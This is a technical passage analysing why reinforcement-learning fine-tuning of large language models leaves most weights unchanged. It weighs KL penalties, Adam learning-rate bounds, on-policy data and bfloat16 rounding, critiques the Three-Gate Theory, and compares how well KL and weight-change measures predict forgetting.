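In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Their definition of RL includes methods such as DPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of rated responses.

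| Model after training | Method | KL term? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | Yes | 96.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | Yes | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | No | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Yes | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | Yes | 81.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | Yes | 80.8% |
| Eurus 2 7B | PRIME | No | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | No | 76.9% |
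| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | Yes | 68.5% |

RL training left an average of 84% of weights unchanged in runs with a KL penalty and 80% in runs without one. The runs also differ in model, data and training length, so this small gap is weak evidence about the penalty's effect. The run that changed the largest share of weights used a KL penalty.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the KL term. The share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with the term and 68.8% without it. They concluded that KL regularisation has limited impact on this share, as does gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient.

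Zhu and colleagues repeated the count on newer checkpoints with their stricter bfloat16 test. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Their run on Qwen3-8B-Base used no KL penalty and left 79.7% of weights unchanged. Another group's GRPO run from the same base model left 79.9% unchanged.

Training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO left the singular values of its weight matrices nearly unchanged, and so did training it with SimPO, whose loss, unlike DPO's, contains no reference model.

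*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 in GRPO, but measured task performance instead of changes in weights. Both settings gave similar gains on the target task and similar losses on other tasks, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions, where the penalty made a difference.

These results have two main limits. The usual values of β are small, so a much stronger penalty could still have an effect, and none of the comparisons includes a measurement of how far the weights moved. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested a strong penalty on small models, using β = 1 where 0.04 is common, but it compared how many successful samples a model needs to learn. The medical-advice experiment described earlier did compare norms, and the penalty led to a larger norm, but the training was supervised.

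The missing experiment is to train several copies of one model with the same seed, learning rate and number of updates, varying only β (for example 0, 0.001, 0.05 and 1), then save the 32-bit weights and report the L2 distance and Fisher norm of each run. Comparing the runs at equal reward would also help, because a penalty could reduce how far the weights move just by slowing learning. The Fisher formula predicts that a higher β will reduce the Fisher norm much more than the L2 distance, since the penalty barely acts on flat directions.

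### The limit set by the learning rate and the number of updates

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the size of its steps depends mainly on how the gradient varies over time. The paper gives the standard learning rate for RL fine-tuning as about 0.000001, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining.

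A typical Adam step moves each weight by no more than the learning rate η, although a large gradient after a run of small ones can produce a step several times that size. Over T updates, a weight can move by roughly ηT at most. The 1,200-update run described earlier, with η = 0.000001, could move each weight by about 0.0012 at most, so the L2 distance for the whole 7-billion-parameter model could not be much more than 100.

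This limit holds for any β and any KL. A weight would reach it only if every step pushed that weight in the same direction. If the steps point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and a weight typically moves η√T, or about 0.000035.

The table shows both cases for 1,200 updates of a model with 7 billion weights. The last column assumes the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the software adds up the updates in 32-bit precision and rounds the results to bfloat16 at the end.

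| Learning rate | Direction of steps | Typical movement | L2 distance | Unchanged in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Random | 0.000035 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 0.000001 | Always the same | 0.0012 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.00001 | Random | 0.00035 | 29 | 10% |
| 0.00001 | Always the same | 0.012 | 1,000 | 0% |

Random movement at a typical RL learning rate thus leaves 64% of the weights unchanged, well within the range Zhu and colleagues measured. The calculation includes no KL penalty, and the only property of the model it uses is the size of its weights.

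Under the same assumptions, halving the random movement would raise the share of unchanged weights from 64% to about 80%. The difference of one percentage point that Mukherjee and colleagues found in their controlled comparison would therefore correspond to a change of only a few per cent in the typical movement. This inference is rough, because the count of unchanged weights gives little information about weights that moved a long way.

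Adam also weakens the penalty's influence on distance. It rescales the gradient, including the penalty's contribution, so a larger β does not make individual steps much shorter, though it can make successive steps cancel. Once the reward and the penalty balance in a steep direction, the average gradient there is close to zero and the steps go back and forth. In flat directions, the penalty may be too weak to balance the reward during the run.

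The number of updates only partly explains how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues followed a PRIME run and found that the share of unchanged weights fell as training continued, then levelled off near 80%. Zhu and colleagues examined several checkpoints trained from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. A run of more than 3,000 steps left 38% of weights unchanged, while three other GRPO runs left 46% to 54%. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps.

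The choice of optimiser can also greatly affect how the weights change, even when the objective is the same. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD, which follows the plain gradient, performed competitively in RL and changed far fewer weights than AdamW. SGD doesn't enlarge small gradients, so more of its steps are small enough to be rounded away.

### How on-policy data could reduce movement

Mukherjee and colleagues think sparse updates come mainly from training on data that the model itself is likely to produce. They compared supervised and preference training on data close to the model's own distribution and on data far from it.

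| Training | Data close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct responses | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated with fresh responses | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT on the same data | Yes | 81.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |
| DPO without that SFT stage (Zephyr 7B) | No | 7.7% |

The training data predicts these results better than whether the model was trained with SFT or RL. But several of the models are public checkpoints from different groups, which may have used different learning rates and numbers of updates. The calculation above shows that those settings alone can greatly change the count.

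On-policy data could plausibly keep the weights close. The gradient of a response's log-probability averages to zero over the model's own responses, so training the model to imitate an unfiltered sample of them gives a gradient that is zero on average. A reward makes the average non-zero, but in a small batch the noise can still be much larger than the signal. By contrast, responses from another source push many weights in a consistent direction from batch to batch.

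Under Adam, this consistency matters more than the gradient's size. Noisy gradients would move the weights roughly like the random steps in the table, and consistent gradients would move them roughly like the steps that always point the same way. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that difference alone would leave about 64% of weights unchanged with noisy gradients and 0% with consistent ones, which resembles the published contrast between RL and SFT.

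This explanation still needs a direct test. Someone could save checkpoints throughout an RL run and an SFT run with the same learning rate, and check whether the L2 distance grows in proportion to the number of updates or to its square root. The answer may differ between steep and flat directions. The roughly quadratic growth of KL in earlier RLHF runs suggests that the part of the movement that changes the outputs keeps a fairly consistent direction. Noise could still account for most of the L2 distance, because there are far more flat directions than steep ones.

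On-policy training can also keep the KL low without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, analysed rewards that are simply right or wrong. Suppose the original model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Among all policies that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL from the original drops the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. Its KL is

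KL = −log p

If the model is right a quarter of the time, this is 1.39 nats for the whole response. Imitating correct answers from another model could lead to a much larger KL divergence, because the original model may have assigned their wording a very low probability.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. They acknowledge that the proof assumes a family of policies that neural networks do not generally form. The proof also concerns distance between outputs, so it doesn't show that RL finds the nearest suitable weights.

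Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to follow instructions and measured a KL of 61.1 after SFT on a larger model's responses, 52.4 after SFT on its own initial responses, and 2.6 after GRPO. They list one default learning rate for each model, so the optimiser's limit per update was probably the same for all three methods. These GRPO runs used β = 0.05, so the penalty may have contributed to the low KL.

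The middle value fits poorly with the simplest version of the on-policy explanation. Training on responses from the initial model did not keep the KL low, even though Mukherjee and colleagues found that similar training changed few weights. This may be because the data becomes less on-policy as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT caused much less forgetting. They also used a high learning rate of 0.0001 for the small models, which allows large movements even when the data starts out close to the model's own.

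### Rounding and the appearance of sparsity

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues changed the number format instead. Their RL runs, which had no KL penalty, produced sparse updates in bfloat16. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically but the updates were not sparse. The performance therefore didn't depend on leaving those weights unchanged.

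How rounding affects the real distance depends on the training software. If the software keeps 32-bit running totals of the weights, as in Zhu and colleagues' runs, small steps still add up. If it adds each step directly to a bfloat16 weight, any step smaller than half the gap to the next bfloat16 value is lost. Steps of 0.00001 would then leave weights larger than about 0.004 unchanged, and steps of 0.000001 would leave those larger than about 0.0005 unchanged, which is 98% of the weights in the example above.

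Rounding can therefore keep weights close to their starting values when the software updates bfloat16 weights directly. But developers may respond by raising the learning rate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that direct bfloat16 updates need a higher rate to make up for the steps lost to rounding.

With 32-bit totals, rounding has little effect on the L2 distance. In the random-movement example, rounding leaves 64% of the weights unchanged but makes many of the others appear to move further than they did. These effects nearly cancel, so the L2 distance between the bfloat16 checkpoints is only about 3% smaller than between the 32-bit ones.

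Counting unchanged weights can even rank two updates in the wrong order by distance. Suppose one update to a 7-billion-parameter model changes 10% of the weights by 0.001 each, and another changes all of them by 0.0001 each. The first leaves 90% of the weights unchanged, but its L2 distance is 26, about three times the second's 8.4.

Rounding may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found that the normalisation layers hardly changed, while updates were similarly sparse in nearly every kind of weight matrix. The weights in normalisation layers are usually much larger than the others, so they have to move further before their bfloat16 values change.

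Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only the weights that had changed in an earlier run and froze the rest. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the earlier run. They take this as evidence that the frozen weights play little role. However, no weight can move far in a short run with a learning rate of 0.000001, so the two runs could agree this closely even if the frozen weights mattered. A better test would compare the distance between the two trained models with the distance each moved during training.

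### The Three-Gate Theory

Zhu and colleagues combine several of these causes in their Three-Gate Theory. The first gate, the KL anchor, limits how much each on-policy update can change the policy. The second, model geometry, steers the update away from the principal directions of the pretrained weights and towards directions of low curvature. The third, precision, hides the smallest changes through bfloat16 rounding.

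The KL anchor is separate from the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues turned the penalty off in their own runs to keep its effects separate from those of RL itself. Their bound on how far the weights move covers only one update and depends on an unmeasured minimum curvature, so it doesn't establish that the weights stay close over a whole run.

The evidence for the geometry gate comes from five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, the overlap is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer examined, it averaged about 0.58, compared with 0.43 for randomly chosen weights. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

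Rounding alone could produce much of this overlap. Small weights need smaller updates to change their stored bfloat16 values, so two runs that start from the same model will tend to change the same small weights. If the weights are normally distributed and both runs move every weight by independent random amounts, large enough to change 60% of the stored values (roughly the share implied by the 0.43 baseline), the expected overlap is about 0.55. This is close to the measured value, even though the calculation assumes that the model's geometry has no effect on the updates.

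Zhu and colleagues then changed the geometry to test whether it was the cause. They applied the function-preserving changes described earlier to Qwen3-4B-Base, rotating the value and output matrices in two layers and shuffling the attention heads in one of them. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates.

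The experiment shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on how the model's weights are arranged. It is weaker evidence about curvature, because a rotation leaves the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix unchanged. Every weight change in the original model has a rotated counterpart with the same length and the same KL. Plain gradient training would produce exactly that counterpart, so the rotated model would learn the same thing by changing different entries. The positions of the changed weights would then overlap less, even though the geometry had affected both runs in the same way.

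Shuffling heads moves each weight to a new position, so comparing the same positions before and after compares different weights. Zhu and colleagues don't describe reversing the shuffle before measuring the overlap. Rotation changes which entries are small, so the rounding explanation also predicts less overlap.

Comparing 32-bit updates would help separate these explanations. If the largest movements still occur in the same places across runs, rounding can't be the cause. Reversing the rotation before comparing the updates would then show whether the two models moved in equivalent directions.

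RL was found to rotate the principal directions less than SFT did. This is stronger evidence of a real difference because it does not rely on counting weights. In one comparison, the RL and SFT models both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and had similar mathematics scores. But a smaller update usually causes less rotation, whatever its direction. Dividing each model's rotation by the size of its update would show how much of the difference comes from the update's direction.

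### Predicting forgetting from KL and weight change

People often want the weights to stay close because they hope the model will keep its earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting much better than any measure of weight change they tested.

Most of this evidence comes from a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even and to classify pictures of clothing. In the digit task, any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions were equally good. The network was then trained further on the digits alone to measure how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

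The experiments used GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and SFT with three ways of choosing the labels. Including checkpoints from partway through training, this gave about 500 runs per method. For each measurement, a quadratic curve was fitted to predict forgetting, and R² gave the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL with the original model first | 0.96 |
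| KL with the trained model first | 0.93 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

The RL penalty uses the KL with the trained model first, and this KL predicted forgetting almost as well as the KL with the original model first. The table has no entry for the plain L2 norm. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the KL with the original model first had an R² of 0.71, a weaker fit that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

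One of the SFT methods used labels chosen to minimize the KL while getting every answer right. It caused less forgetting than RL, which suggests that the training data's effect on the outputs matters more than whether the algorithm is RL.

The weak result for the Fisher-weighted norm may seem surprising, because the Fisher formula is supposed to approximate KL. The norm also appears to have had an advantage, since Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the earlier task, where the forgetting happened, but measured the KL on the new one. Several things could explain the poor prediction.

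The Fisher matrix describes the model before training, and the weight changes may have been too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. Suppose the original model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and training reduces it to 0.5. Given the true logit change, the Fisher formula predicts a KL of 0.10 nats, but the actual KL is 1.61. The formula underestimates the KL because small logit changes barely affect an almost certain prediction, but a large one can still change it greatly.

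Many implementations also use only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which ignores interactions between weights. In the two-weight model from earlier, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) gives a KL of 0.0040 nats, while moving to (1.1, 0.9) gives only 0.00001. Using only the diagonal gives about 0.0020 for both moves. If Shenfeld and colleagues used only the diagonal, some of the missing information was in the off-diagonal entries.

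KL doesn't always predict forgetting reliably. Chen and colleagues measured both in 18 language-model runs, covering two models, three tasks and three training methods. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an R² of only 0.27. This result doesn't seem to come from a few extreme KL values, because the rank correlation is similar, at about 0.54.

Differences between the tasks could be part of the reason. The KL values reach 1,255, which suggests that they are totals per response, so tasks with longer answers would tend to have higher values. After GRPO on a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a KL of 70.6 and performed slightly better on other tasks than before. After SFT on its own initial responses to general-knowledge questions, the model had a KL of only 39.3, but its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 percentage points.
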